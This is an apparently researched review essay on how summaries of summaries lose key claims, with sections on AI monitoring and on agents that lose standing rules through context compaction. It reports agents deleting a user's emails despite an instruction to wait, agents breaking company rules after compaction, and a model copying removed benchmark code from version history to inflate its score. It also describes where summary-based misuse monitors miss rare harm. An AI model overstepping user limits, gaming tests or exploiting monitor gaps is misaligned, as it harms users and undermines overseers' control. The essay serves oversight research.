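Acharjee, Aich and colleagues built the largest collection of chains of this kind, producing 700 chains from more than 200 paragraphs taken from news articles, medical abstracts, legal case summaries, Wikipedia and scientific reports. In the human chains, five people in turn each wrote a summary of 50 to 60 words, and only the first saw the original. Five models did the same task, each in its own chains. In mixed chains, a person summarised a model's summary or a model summarised a person's.

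The main measure was entailment, an automatic estimate of how likely the final summary is to follow from the original. It averaged 0.46 for people and between 0.66 and 0.82 for the five models. The table shows this and the other measures.

| Measure | People, five steps | Models, five steps | Person then model, two steps | Model then person, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (higher is better) | 0.46 | 0.66–0.82 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
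| Similarity in meaning to the original (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.63–0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Overlap in wording with the original (higher is better) | 0.25 | 0.14–0.41 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Average change per step (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.11–0.21 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Unsupported content (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.18–0.34 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Entropy of facts (lower is better) | 0.066 | 0.031–0.092 | 0.091 | 0.077 |

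In Acharjee and colleagues' figures, the average change per step was larger for people than for any of the five models. They write the opposite in their conclusion, that chains of models drift most and human chains are more stable. This is probably a mistake, because their discussion of the results agrees with the figures. They are also inconsistent about the models, mentioning only Llama 3 8B in the limitations section.

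The mixed chains cannot be compared with the others, because they had two steps and the others had five. Acharjee and colleagues report that mixed chains beat both people and models on entailment and unsupported content. This would be wrong even if the chains were the same length, because one system, Compound Beta, scored slightly better than both kinds of mixed chain on both measures. They also conclude that a model can repair a person's summary. But the person-first and model-first chains differ by only about 0.02 on entailment and on similarity, with each order ahead on one measure, and a model given only the summary has no access to what the person left out.

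#### What the measures count

The average change per step compares each summary with the one before it, not with the original. Suppose a first summary differs from the original by 0.5 and the next four copy it word for word. The average change is 0.1, which is better than any figure in the table, even though the first step changed the text a great deal. ChatGPT made most of its cuts at the first step in the experiment by Breithaupt and colleagues, so this measure would make any model that behaves the same way look better than it is.

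The entropy measure has a more serious fault, which is that it measures how uncertain survival is and not whether facts survived. It calculates −p × ln(p) for each fact, where p is the probability that the fact has survived, then adds up the results and averages them over the steps. A fact that has almost certainly survived, with p = 0.92, contributes 0.077, and one that has almost certainly disappeared, with p = 0.02, contributes 0.078. A chain that had certainly lost everything would get a perfect score of zero. The values of p also come from a score for similarity in meaning, so they are not really probabilities.

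The measure of unsupported content is meant to show how far each summary goes beyond the original. Acharjee and colleagues describe it as whether the original entails the summary, but their formula requires the summary to entail the original. A short summary of a long paragraph can be entirely accurate without implying everything in the paragraph, so the formula as written would count every omission as an invention. Acharjee and colleagues probably used the definition they gave in words, because the models would be unlikely to score so well under the formula.

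On that more likely reading, entailment ignores omissions. "The agent repaired the fault, and all tests pass" follows from the invented work log, so it would score well despite omitting the finding about the test file. Vague summaries can also score well. Compound Beta had the highest entailment score but the least overlap with the original's wording, and its similarity in meaning (0.63) was almost the same as people's (0.62). Acharjee and colleagues think it captured the core meaning in different words. It may also have written general statements that were hard to contradict.

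None of these measures counts key claims. The entailment scores suggest that the people in this experiment added or contradicted more than the models did, which fits the invented details in the retold stories, but the scores don't show that the models would have been more likely to preserve a warning.

### Careful writers and experts

The low human scores may also be partly due to the participants. Acharjee and colleagues don't describe who they were or how well they knew the subjects. Summaries by more careful human writers can score higher than those by models.

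*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared existing human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The material included very long documents and European legislation. In blind comparisons, readers ranked the human summary above any given model's in 66 to 90 per cent of cases. They rated the human summaries higher for information and faithfulness, but found those by GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent. The human advantage in information and faithfulness grew when the researchers used newly written human summaries, which no model could have seen in training.

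Stronger models have appeared since then, so the gap may have narrowed, and the experiment covers only one step. But it does show why fluency is a bad guide to content. People's summaries were shorter relative to the source yet contained more of what readers considered important, so the difference was in what they selected.

Experts also preserved the limits of a conclusion better than the models did, by a margin that varied by model. Based on the coefficients that Peters and Chin-Yee report, the odds of overgeneralising a medical article were about twice as high for GPT-4 Turbo as for the experts, and about 29 times as high for DeepSeek. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect. However, the experts were writing for other doctors, while the models received no instruction about their audience.

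Results from anonymous volunteers are therefore a low standard for models to beat. An organisation that replaced its experienced analysts with a chain of models could lose more than Acharjee and colleagues' figures suggest, even if the models did better than most people.

### Differences in mechanism

Several differences between people and models could explain these results. Researchers have measured some of them directly, while others are inferences from separate experiments.

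#### Memory

The best-established difference between people and models is in memory. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*. People could repeat lists of 6.88 digits on average, while every model repeated lists of 20 without error. The models also had close to perfect scores at reproducing a short story. People could no longer see the material when they answered, but the models still had it in their context windows.

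Telling the models to imitate someone with a limited memory helped little on most tasks. The researchers then made the models answer from at most four notes they had written while reading. This brought their scores closer to people's, but they still made different mistakes from people. Models working from notes often left off the end of a list of digits, which people rarely did. After one wrong digit, the next was also wrong 94 per cent of the time for these models and 71 per cent for people.

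Even if a model forgot as much as a person overall, it might forget different things. This matters for compaction, where an agent works from its own notes. When a model has the whole text in view, forgetting can't explain why a hedge disappears, so the cause must be what the model selects or how it rewrites.

#### Variety

People differ from one another more than copies of a model do. In the experiment by Breithaupt and colleagues, people's retellings varied significantly more in length than ChatGPT's. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) reports that models' ratings of emotional words and pictures were also much more uniform than people's. Using models from several developers may add less variety than hoped. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues found that all five models they tested had a similar style. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested the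 creativity of AI models*, describes a study by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett in which different chatbots gave very similar answers to creative tasks.

The effect of this uniformity on key claims is an inference, but simple arithmetic shows what it could be. If each person has an even chance of dropping a certain kind of hedge, such a hedge survives a chain of five people one time in 32, or about 3 per cent of the time. If a model instead always keeps half of these hedges and always drops the other half, half of them survive all five steps, and all the losses happen at the first.

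The model does much better than people in a single chain, but running the chain again does not help, because the same hedges disappear every time. With people, the chance that at least one chain keeps a given hedge rises from 3 per cent with one chain to 27 per cent with ten separate chains. Real models vary more than this, especially at a high temperature. Still, when several copies of a model give an overseer the same account, their agreement is not strong evidence that nothing is missing.

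#### Instructions

Changing the instruction can reverse the difference between people and models. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) asked people and GPT-4o to elaborate creatively on a story over 25 rounds. Each participant chose a story from neighbouring positions in a grid and added to it. The original was about a man called John who thinks he has lost his key, until he hears his cat playing with it behind the door. The words "John", "cat" and "keys" lasted to the end only in the all-human network. The models' stories drifted towards dreams and outer space.

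When retelling a story, ChatGPT repeated itself while people made things up, but here the models dropped the original and people kept it. Models therefore can't be described as generally more or less faithful than people.

In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) used a similar grid to study statements about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. Over eight rounds, participants chose a statement that their neighbours would probably agree with and revised it. At the end, the researchers scored how much opinions still varied within each network. The human network scored 0.45, and networks of the model Grok averaged 0.36. When the researchers told Grok to give its own opinion instead, the average rose to 0.57. Changing the prompt changed the score more than replacing people with models did. The human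 network ran only once, so its score could easily have been higher or lower.

These experiments show that models respond strongly to the wording of a task, but not that they follow limits on length and format more closely than people do. Closer compliance seems likely, since people get tired or misread instructions, but a direct test would have to give people and models the same limits and count the violations. If models do comply more closely, that has a drawback, because a model that always produces exactly one page will do so even when the material needs two, whereas a person might ask for more space.

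#### Odd messages

A person who receives a puzzling message may question it, which could catch an error before it spreads. This is only an inference, and Allport and Postman doubted that listeners often question what they hear. Bartlett's participants usually made an odd passage more sensible without noting that it had puzzled them. A model could do the same, or it could report the problem if its instructions allowed that. To compare people and models, an experimenter would have to plant contradictions in the messages and give both a way to report them.

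#### Emotion

The evidence that people and models differ in how well they preserve emotional content is weaker than it first appears. In the one comparison that used the same stories, ratings of happiness and sadness hardly changed over three retellings, whether people or ChatGPT had written them. Breithaupt and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT preserves the feeling by keeping the situation that caused it, while people invent events to fit the feeling.

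In *Lost Before Translation*, strong feelings faded when several posts shared a text, but the study used different material, much longer chains and a different instruction. Any of these could explain the emotional changes, rather than a difference between models and people. If Breithaupt and colleagues are right about the two routes, an alarmed summary from a person is weaker evidence about what happened than an equally alarmed one from a model, because the person may have kept the alarm but given it a different cause.

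### An experiment that could settle the question

A matched experiment would give people and models the same texts, instructions, length limits and number of steps, then change one condition at a time. The texts could be 150 work logs, each short enough for a person to read in one sitting. Each log would contain one finding, stated with a hedge and a source, that makes rejection the right decision. Other logs without such a finding would show how often a chain invents a warning.

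Half the people and half the models would have the text in view as they wrote. The other people would write from memory, and the other models would work only from a few notes of their own. Some model chains would use copies of one model and others would combine several, to show whether variety matters. At every step, graders who didn't know who had written a summary would record whether it kept the finding, its hedge and its source. Finally, new readers would accept or reject each repair after reading only the last summary.

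It would also help to know why a finding disappeared. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) describes research that separates whether people lose information when they read it, when they remember it or when they choose what to pass on. After each person or model had written its summary, the experimenter could ask whether the text it had read contained any reason to reject the repair. A summariser that answered correctly but had left the finding out must have noticed it and decided not to include it.

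The experiment would be a manageable size. Researchers would need about 150 chains in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between survival rates of 60 and 75 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. With five steps per chain, that would take 750 human summaries per condition, or 1,500 for both. If each person summarised three different logs, as Breithaupt and colleagues' participants retold three different stories, 500 people would be enough, fewer than the 879 whom Shiiku and colleagues recruited. PsyNet, the software Shiiku and colleagues used, can already run chains in which people and models take set positions, as *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes.

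If people with the text in view kept as many findings as the models did, memory would explain most of the gap, and we could set aside experiments that rely on recall when judging oversight schemes. If people and models also tended to lose findings in the same logs, we could use human results to predict which claims a model would drop. But if they lost findings in different logs, even identical survival rates would be a coincidence, and an overseer could learn what to look for only from tests on models. The same logs could then be summarized in a tree that merges 12 summaries at a time, to see whether the answer holds when findings from many summaries have to fit into one.

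## Summaries of summaries in training and monitoring

OpenAI's book summariser and Anthropic's monitoring system are based on the view that summaries of summaries are reliable if someone can check each step. Both systems were useful, but neither company measured how often the final summary lost a claim that would have changed a reader's decision.

### Training on one summary at a time

Wu and colleagues built their system on GPT-3, whose context window held only 2,048 tokens. A program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, around 200 for an average book, and the model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens. After the first round of merging, each merge joined up to eight summaries, and most trees of summaries reached height 3. The top summary could have at most 384 tokens, or about two for each passage. The model also received, as context, as many of its earlier summaries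 from the same level of the tree as would fit.

Training began with people writing summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's summaries of the same text and chose the better one based on coverage, accuracy and coherence. They also had to allow for length, so that a longer summary would not win just by covering more. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices.

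This saved a great deal of human time. A reviewer needed more than 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as for one of the small tasks.

But each summary was a separate task with its own reward, and no reward passed from one part of the tree to another. If the top summary missed the point of a book because a passage summary had left out an important clue, training did nothing to correct the passage summary. In the invented work log, reviewers might reasonably approve of "updated the program and its tests" as a summary of the ninth section. Training would then encourage more summaries like it, even if they led overseers to accept faulty repairs.

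The model also had to merge summaries that models had written, so each round of training changed the summaries it would have to merge next. As a result, it was always working on text somewhat different from the text it had trained on, an effect called auto-induced distributional shift. The effect is stronger higher up the tree, where summaries are built on more model-written text. Wu and colleagues did not measure its size, but they tried to limit it by training on single passages first, then on the first merge, and only later on whole trees. More training on passages also generally improved the ratings of the merged summaries above them.

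### What the book summaries left out

For the final test, Wu and colleagues used 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15 per cent scored 5. Human summaries sometimes received the same scores, but their average score was significantly higher than the model's.

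Raters complained most often that the model confused characters. It also tended to report minor events and miss the essence of a book. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

A summary of the novel *In an Instant* shows how this could change a verdict. According to the human summary, a girl called Finn dies when her family's vehicle crashes in the snow, and watches over the survivors as a ghost. Her brother Oz later dies in the cold after a family friend, Bob, tricks him, and Bob is arrested for negligent homicide. In one of the model's summaries, which the raters gave 2 out of 7, Finn's friend Mo dies in the crash and then appears at a wedding, Oz is another character's brother, and Bob is missing. A careful reader could tell that something was wrong with Mo's story, but would have no reason to think that anyone was to blame for Oz's death.

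This was one of the model's weaker summaries, and current models would be much less likely to mix up the characters. Some of the other errors came from the method as well as the model. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and called it a marriage proposal. A reviewer who saw only the same passage would have had little reason to object.

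The model also added information from its training. When Wu and colleagues gave it a Harry Potter book in which they had changed many of the characters' names, including the villain's, it still replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort". This resembles the drift towards prior expectations in iterated learning, and an overseer should worry about it most when the record contains something unusual.

Wu and colleagues found that moving the points where the program divided a book into passages changed the final summary considerably, even when the model always chose the most probable next token. A claim lost in one tree of summaries might therefore survive in another built from the same text.

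### Whether quality fell towards the top

Summaries of full books scored significantly lower than summaries at any single step. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate as summaries are summarized again. But the raters also applied different standards, because those judging a single step compared the summary only with its direct input, while those judging full-book summaries had read the books. Part of the gap may come from errors that were already present but that nobody checking a single step could have seen. In either case, good ratings at every step did not guarantee a good final summary.

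The summaries being merged also got worse at higher levels. When reviewers found these inputs less coherent, they agreed less often about which of two merged summaries was better. Reviewers therefore agreed least about the summaries that covered the most material.

Training on whole trees brought no clear benefit. A model trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages of each book and on merging their summaries did about as well, and the last model trained on whole trees was worse at every level than the one before it. Wu and colleagues could not explain this decline or rule out a bug, so it is weak evidence about summarising itself.

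They also tested how much information reached the top summary by having a second model answer questions about books and films from the summaries alone. Its answers matched the correct ones better when it read all the summaries from the level just below the top (21.0 out of 100 on a measure of word overlap) than when it read only the top summary (18.5). The lower summaries are longer when joined together, so they should contain more answers, but the result confirms that the last merge removed information some readers would have wanted.

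In a small informal test, Wu and colleagues added the question to the prompt at every step of the tree. They judged that someone could correctly answer 29 of 100 questions from the resulting top-level summaries, compared with 10 from ordinary ones. This supports the compaction researchers' view that what survives depends on the summary's purpose. But an overseer has to know the question before the summarising starts, and has to run the whole tree again for each new question.

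In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) also warn that repeated merging can amplify a model's inventions. They used Llama 3.1 models to summarise US court documents and novels of more than 100,000 tokens. When they passed selected source passages up the tree in place of the summaries, the final summaries agreed more closely with the source on automatic measures. But the intermediate summaries were still important for covering the whole document, and the best results most often came from giving the model both the summaries and sentences taken from the source. A tree that passes up only summaries therefore seems to lose accuracy it could have kept.

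### Trees and running summaries

Chang and colleagues used GPT-4 to write tree summaries and running summaries of 100 recent books. Four annotators read the summaries without the books and marked anything confusing, such as a character who appeared without explanation. They marked 840 problems in the running summaries and 353 in the tree summaries.

When the annotators compared the summaries directly, they still preferred the running summary's level of detail in 83 per cent of cases, against 11 per cent for the tree's summary. But they preferred the tree's summary for structure (59 per cent against 35) and overall (54 against 44).

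Most of the marked problems were omissions, but only omissions that left a visible gap, such as an investigation that the summary mentions without explaining. Someone who hasn't read the book can't notice an investigation that the summary leaves out completely. "The agent repaired the fault, and all tests pass" would get a perfect score for coherence, whatever it omitted. The experiment therefore gives good evidence about how well the two kinds of summary read, but very little about which kind keeps more key claims.

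Running summaries were more coherent when the model read a book in larger pieces, and so went through fewer rounds of summarising. With Claude 2 and pieces of 2,048 tokens, an average book took about 93 pieces, and 78.6 per cent of the sentences in the running summaries had no coherence error. With pieces of 88,000 tokens, an average book took only three, and the figure rose to 90.9 per cent, about the same as for a tree. But with these larger pieces, Claude 2 tended to omit important material from the beginning or middle of what it read. Its summary of a novel about several generations of a family left out the entire story of the first generation.

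*BookAsSumQA* later compared the two methods by content. Models wrote summaries of 30 novels, each at most 300 tokens long and focused on a theme such as crime or romance. Another model tried to answer questions about the book from the summary. With GPT-4o mini, the answers scored 22.5 out of 100 for word overlap using tree summaries and 21.9 using running summaries. The tree scored slightly higher for both short and long books, but its score fell from 25.7 for books under 20,000 words to 20.5 for those over 200,000.

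The difference between the two methods is too small to show which one an overseer should use. The questions also favoured information that is likely to survive summarising, because they were about relationships that a model had rated as highly important or that came up repeatedly. They might never have covered a single inconspicuous event, such as the edit in entry 412. For the longest books, a system that found relevant passages in the text and answered from them did as well as the tree, scoring 20.6.

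### Reading everything at once

Models can now read many long records at once, so an overseer could sometimes skip the tree and ask for a single summary of the whole text. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) found that this approach also has problems in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, a study of 50 European Parliament debates and five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They compared flat summaries, which a model writes from the full debate in one step, with summaries built up in stages.

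Ordinary similarity measures were no use for checking whether a summary reported each speaker correctly. In an invented debate about spending money on doughnuts, swapping two speakers' views lowered the similarity score less than an accurate paraphrase did. Cunningham and colleagues therefore had another model reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary, then compared the reconstruction with the original speech.

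Flat summaries gave less accurate accounts of speakers in the middle of a debate. The two smallest models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, left many of these speakers out, while GPT-5 showed the least bias. Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers in your summary" had no significant effect on this bias.

Summarising in stages did help. In the more elaborate version, a model summarised each speech under fixed headings, including the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments and the proposals. It then combined the entries under each heading and wrote the final summary from these. This made the treatment of speakers more even in all five models. Based on the coefficients that Cunningham and colleagues report, the expected score with Claude Sonnet 4 rose from about 0.17 to 0.26 for a speech in the middle of a debate and fell from 0.46 to 0.38 for the first speech, so the gap narrowed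 partly because the first speech scored lower.

A simpler version, which went straight from the speech summaries to the final one, still treated speakers unequally when used with Phi-4 and Gemma 3. It improved their accounts of late speakers but hardly improved those of speakers in the middle. Under both versions, speakers of languages other than English and members of parties that were not left of centre still tended to be represented less well.

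These results weaken the case against trees, because a model that reads everything at once may lose material too. Entry 412 is about two-thirds of the way through a log of 600 entries, where such a model might well neglect it. A tree at least has a model read every section closely once. However, the fixed headings may have helped as much as the extra stages did, since they gave the model specific things to look for in each speech, and a work log has no such obvious structure.

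Readers' preferences are a poor guide to which summarising method keeps more information. In *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization* (Hsu, Mei and Wang, 2025), experts compared summaries of groups of medical studies. When the small model Mistral-7B wrote the summaries, experts chose those built up recursively in 58 per cent of comparisons and flat ones in 36 per cent. They found the recursive summaries much clearer but less relevant to the topic. Human-written summaries, taken from the reviews' own abstracts, won only 20 per cent of comparisons overall but did best on relevance. Summaries organised by topic generally preserved coverage and factual accuracy, so the clearer summaries were not necessarily less complete or accurate. But an overseer who chose a summariser for its readability could end up with less relevant summaries.

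### Monitoring how people use Claude

Anthropic's system has only two levels of summary. A model first reduces each interaction, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, to a structured summary of a few hundred tokens. From these summaries, a model then writes a report, usually on a single user, that describes the kinds of use, cites examples and rates the harm. The company uses that rating to decide what its staff should review. In one case, the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, although its guidance did not specifically cover such attempts.

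Sumers and colleagues had Anthropic staff compare summaries of single interactions with the originals, which came from real use and from deliberate attempts at misuse by colleagues. The staff judged 96 per cent of the summaries accurate enough, and 98 per cent complete enough, to decide whether an interaction was harmful. A summary could pass with minor deficiencies. These are strong results for a single step, especially as the summaries were much shorter than the originals.

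Inadequate summaries are more likely to hide a single harmful act than repeated misuse. If 2 per cent of summaries are inadequate, an account with 200 interactions will have about four. Suppose 50 of the 200 interactions are part of a click farm. Even if all four inadequate summaries fell among those 50, the other 46 would still reveal the pattern. But if the user did only one harmful thing, a single bad summary could hide it. Among 1,000 accounts with one harmful interaction each, about 20 would have an inadequate summary of that interaction. In the remaining accounts, the harmful interaction would be adequately summarised, but the report might still leave it out because it has 199 others to cover.

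The real figure could be higher or lower, because Sumers and colleagues do not report results for harmful interactions separately. A user who wants to hide misuse may also try to mislead the summariser, and Anthropic keeps the exact prompt secret to make this harder.

Sumers and colleagues call the quality of the second level "harder to measure" because the reports draw broader conclusions. Reviewers first read a report. If they agreed that it suggested misuse, they opened the interactions it cited and a random sample of the others. Sumers and colleagues say the reports were highly reliable indicators of how people were using Claude. This procedure is well suited to catching false accusations, but it can't show how often a report left out real misuse, because reviewers had no reason to open the interactions behind a report that looked harmless.

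The same problem affects Sumers and colleagues' measure of recall, the share of harmful accounts that the system classified as harmful. They calculated it by comparing the system's classifications with the reviewers' judgements. If a report omitted some misuse and looked harmless, a reviewer who read nothing else would have called the account harmless, as the system did, and the error would not have lowered the measured recall.

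Similarly, the worst misuse they report from ordinary users is a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. That is reassuring about frequent or repeated misuse, but much less so about rare events. To find out what the reports miss, Anthropic would have to read the originals for some accounts that looked harmless. Sumers and colleagues note that human review of unflagged traffic raises privacy concerns and is impractical at scale.

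### When losing detail is useful

A monitoring system can also drop details on purpose. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool for finding kinds of misbehaviour in AI agents that nobody has thought to look for. A model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why, and leaves out file, function and software library names. Two agents that do the same thing in different programs should therefore get almost identical summaries.

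The tool then places the summaries on a map, with similar ones close together. It highlights areas where one group of actions, such as those of a particular model, is much denser than the others. A reviewer can click on any point to see the original action.

In this way, Zhong and colleagues found a flaw in Commit0, a test in which agents must rewrite code removed from a program. The missing code was still in the project's version history, and a cluster on the map showed that the model MiniMax-M2.5 was copying it from there. After the test's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50 to 18.8 per cent.

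The summaries made such discoveries easier. In a separate test on the coding benchmark SWE-bench, a reviewer following the tool's suggested order would have found the first confirmed case of cheating after about three actions, compared with about 31 without the summaries. The difference was smaller on the other two benchmarks.

However, the tool depends on repeated behaviour. Actions that read the version history made up only 2 per cent of one model's actions on SWE-bench, but those 79 actions were enough to form a visible cluster. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in a single run may not form one. The tool might reveal an agent's habit of editing test files, but the edit in entry 412 would be one point among hundreds.

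Keeping every detail would not necessarily solve this. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent reading the version history to find the answer, it called the action "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem only after they gave it a report describing the exploit. A model summarising this action for an overseer could likewise leave out the important part even when given the full text.

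### Whether the verdict changes

None of these studies compared the verdicts of overseers who read the source with those of overseers who read only the final summary. No such experiment with human overseers appears to have been published.

The closest test comes from *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025), in which Claude models judged whether a Claude agent operating a computer was behaving maliciously. Some monitors judged the agent's actions one step at a time, while others used Anthropic's two-level summary method. The monitors that used summaries detected misuse more often, even when the step-by-step monitors could also read the agent's reasoning. The improvement was larger with Claude 4 Sonnet as the monitor than with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

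This is direct evidence that summaries can improve a verdict, and it supports Sumers and colleagues' argument that some harm becomes visible only across several actions. But the study compared summaries with monitors that judged single steps, so the advantage may have come from considering the whole task. A monitor that read the complete record at once might have done as well or better. The agents' task was also itself harmful, and such a task may leave evidence in many steps, so the result doesn't show what would happen if an agent did 599 acceptable things and one unacceptable one.

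The proposed experiment with 150 work logs could answer that question if another group of readers judged the same repairs from the full logs. The difference between the two groups' error rates would show how much the summaries had raised or lowered accuracy. For records too long for anyone to read, researchers could plant the decisive finding themselves, so that they would know the right verdict.

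## Standing rules lost when agents summarise their own history

AI agents that work for hours routinely summarise their own histories, and researchers have counted how many standing rules survive in the summaries. Some models lost most of the rules and others lost few. This pattern is consistent with the view that a model keeps what it needs for its next steps, but other explanations fit too.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until Yue said so. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records Yue's report that the agent tried to delete emails anyway, despite repeated commands to stop. The same request had worked on a small test inbox. Yue explained, in a post reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, that the real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, during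 which the agent "lost my original instruction". This is Yue's diagnosis, but Wang and colleagues have since produced the same failure in a controlled experiment.

### How compaction works

A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the program that runs an agent sends it the history every time, including the user's messages, the agent's replies and the contents of the files it has opened. Eventually the history outgrows the context window. Anthropic's *Compaction*, a documentation page for developers, explains that the service detects when the input passes a set number of tokens and then has Claude summarise the conversation. The program then starts a fresh context with the summary and an instruction to continue. According to Salle and colleagues, the usual trigger for summarising is 90 to 95 per cent of the window.

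When the context fills up again, the model summarises the previous summary and everything that has happened since. Compaction therefore produces a running summary, and a rule from the user's first message has to survive every update. *RECAP* (2026) formally describes this procedure and a way to train agents to do it.

Some programs resend the system message, which holds the developer's instructions, word for word rather than summarising it. In *Governance Decay*, Chen put the same rules in different places and measured how much more often agents broke them after compaction. The increase was zero for rules in the system message, 50 percentage points in a user's message, 45 in the agent's stored memory and 33 in a tool's output.

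Once a summary omits a rule that exists only in the conversation, neither the agent nor the model that writes the next summary receives that rule again. The agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but it can't recover the rule that way.

*Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) reports an experiment in which the program restored files after compaction and reread the main instruction files, but restored nothing that came only from the conversation. Of 108 successive summaries, 106 contained none of the ten facts that the experiment tracked. The other two contained all ten, and came just after one of the agent's own searches had accidentally brought the facts back into its context. The facts then disappeared again.

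### Three rules in a programming task

Salle and colleagues tracked standing rules through long programming jobs. In their test, ProgramBench, an agent receives a working program with its documentation and has to write new source code that behaves the same way. The user's first message gives three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must produce an original implementation. For each summary, the agent was prompted to include "constraints, or preferences that should persist".

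Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read each summary and recorded which rules were still in it. One of the researchers graded 110 summaries without seeing the model's verdicts, and the two mostly agreed. In 16 of their 21 disagreements, the model had counted a rule as present and the researcher had not, so the true losses are probably slightly larger than published.

On average, the first summary was missing 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93, the fifteenth 2.41 and the thirtieth 2.65. The table shows large differences between models. Its last column gives the average number of compactions per run, across all the benchmarks in the study, when compaction started at 160,000 tokens.

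| Model | Rules missing per summary (of 3) | Summaries missing at least one rule | Summaries missing all three | Compactions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% | 27.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% | 15.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% | 4.9 |

The models that dropped more rules also compacted more often, which exaggerates the rise. Opus probably wrote a good share of the first summaries but few of the tenth and hardly any of the thirtieth, so the average would have risen even if no model's summaries had got worse. Few runs reached a thirtieth summary, and the figure for those that did is close to GPT-5.3-Codex's overall average.

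But the changing mix of models can't explain the whole rise. If every model had dropped rules at its overall average from the start, Opus would have had to write at least two-thirds of the first summaries for them to lack only 0.92 rules on average. Salle and colleagues planned the same number of runs for each model, so Opus's share was probably closer to a third. In that case, the two GPT models' first summaries lacked at most 1.4 rules on average, well below either model's overall figure, and at least one of the two must have dropped more rules in later summaries. So the loss does seem to compound, though less steeply than the pooled figures suggest.

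Other experiments support this. When Chen varied the number of compactions in *Governance Decay*, the share of episodes in which agents broke the rule rose from zero with no compaction to 78 per cent after four. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) tested facts instead of rules, using an agent that read a long document in pieces and repeatedly overwrote its summary. Its recall of 12 facts was about 0.5 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than that of an agent that could look facts up in the source. The two methods showed no difference in a test without repeated compaction.

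### Coding sessions with real users

Researchers supplied the ProgramBench rules, and the agents worked alone. Salle and colleagues also studied 44 recorded sessions in which real users worked with a coding agent. A model extracted 269 constraints that the users had stated before a compaction, and a second step checked whether the next summary preserved each one.

Overall, 19 per cent were lost. Users' descriptions of what to build were lost least often, at 6.2 per cent. Instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, were lost 35.9 per cent of the time, and limits on what the agent could touch 36.8 per cent of the time. A model from a different company repeated the grading and found a higher overall loss (24.5 per cent), but working instructions and limits were still lost much more often than descriptions of what to build.

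This is better evidence about ordinary use than the ProgramBench result, but it covers only one compaction per constraint. The categories are also small. Only 39 of the constraints were instructions about how to work, and the summaries dropped about 14 of them. The difference between rules and features is large enough to take seriously, but the exact percentages could easily change with another 44 sessions.

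### What agents did without the rule

A missing rule does harm only if the agent has a chance to break it. Wang and colleagues built a test that gave an agent that chance. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest which to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The program compacted the history once, at 100,000 tokens. The researchers then continued each of 20 compacted histories five times, with phrases such as "Keep going" that did not authorise deletion.

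No agent deleted anything before compaction, but agents deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions afterwards. Only five of the 20 summaries kept the rule. Agents deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summary lacked the rule (37 per cent) and in two of the 25 whose summary kept it (8 per cent). Because the 100 sessions came from only 20 histories, these percentages are less precise than they would be if each session had its own history.

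The lost rule may not fully explain the deletions. When Wang and colleagues kept the same summaries but repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, agents still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In the session they describe in most detail, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam. An agent that reads such a summary has a stated task that conflicts with the rule, and may follow the task.

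Chen's *Governance Decay* gives the clearest evidence that losing the rule causes the violations. Each episode set a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked for something that would break it. When the rule was fully visible, none of the seven models broke it. After ordinary compaction, they broke it in 30 per cent of episodes, ranging from none for GLM-5.1 to 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. Chen then gave GLM-5.1 a summary without the rule, and it broke the rule 60 per cent of the time. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the violations stopped.

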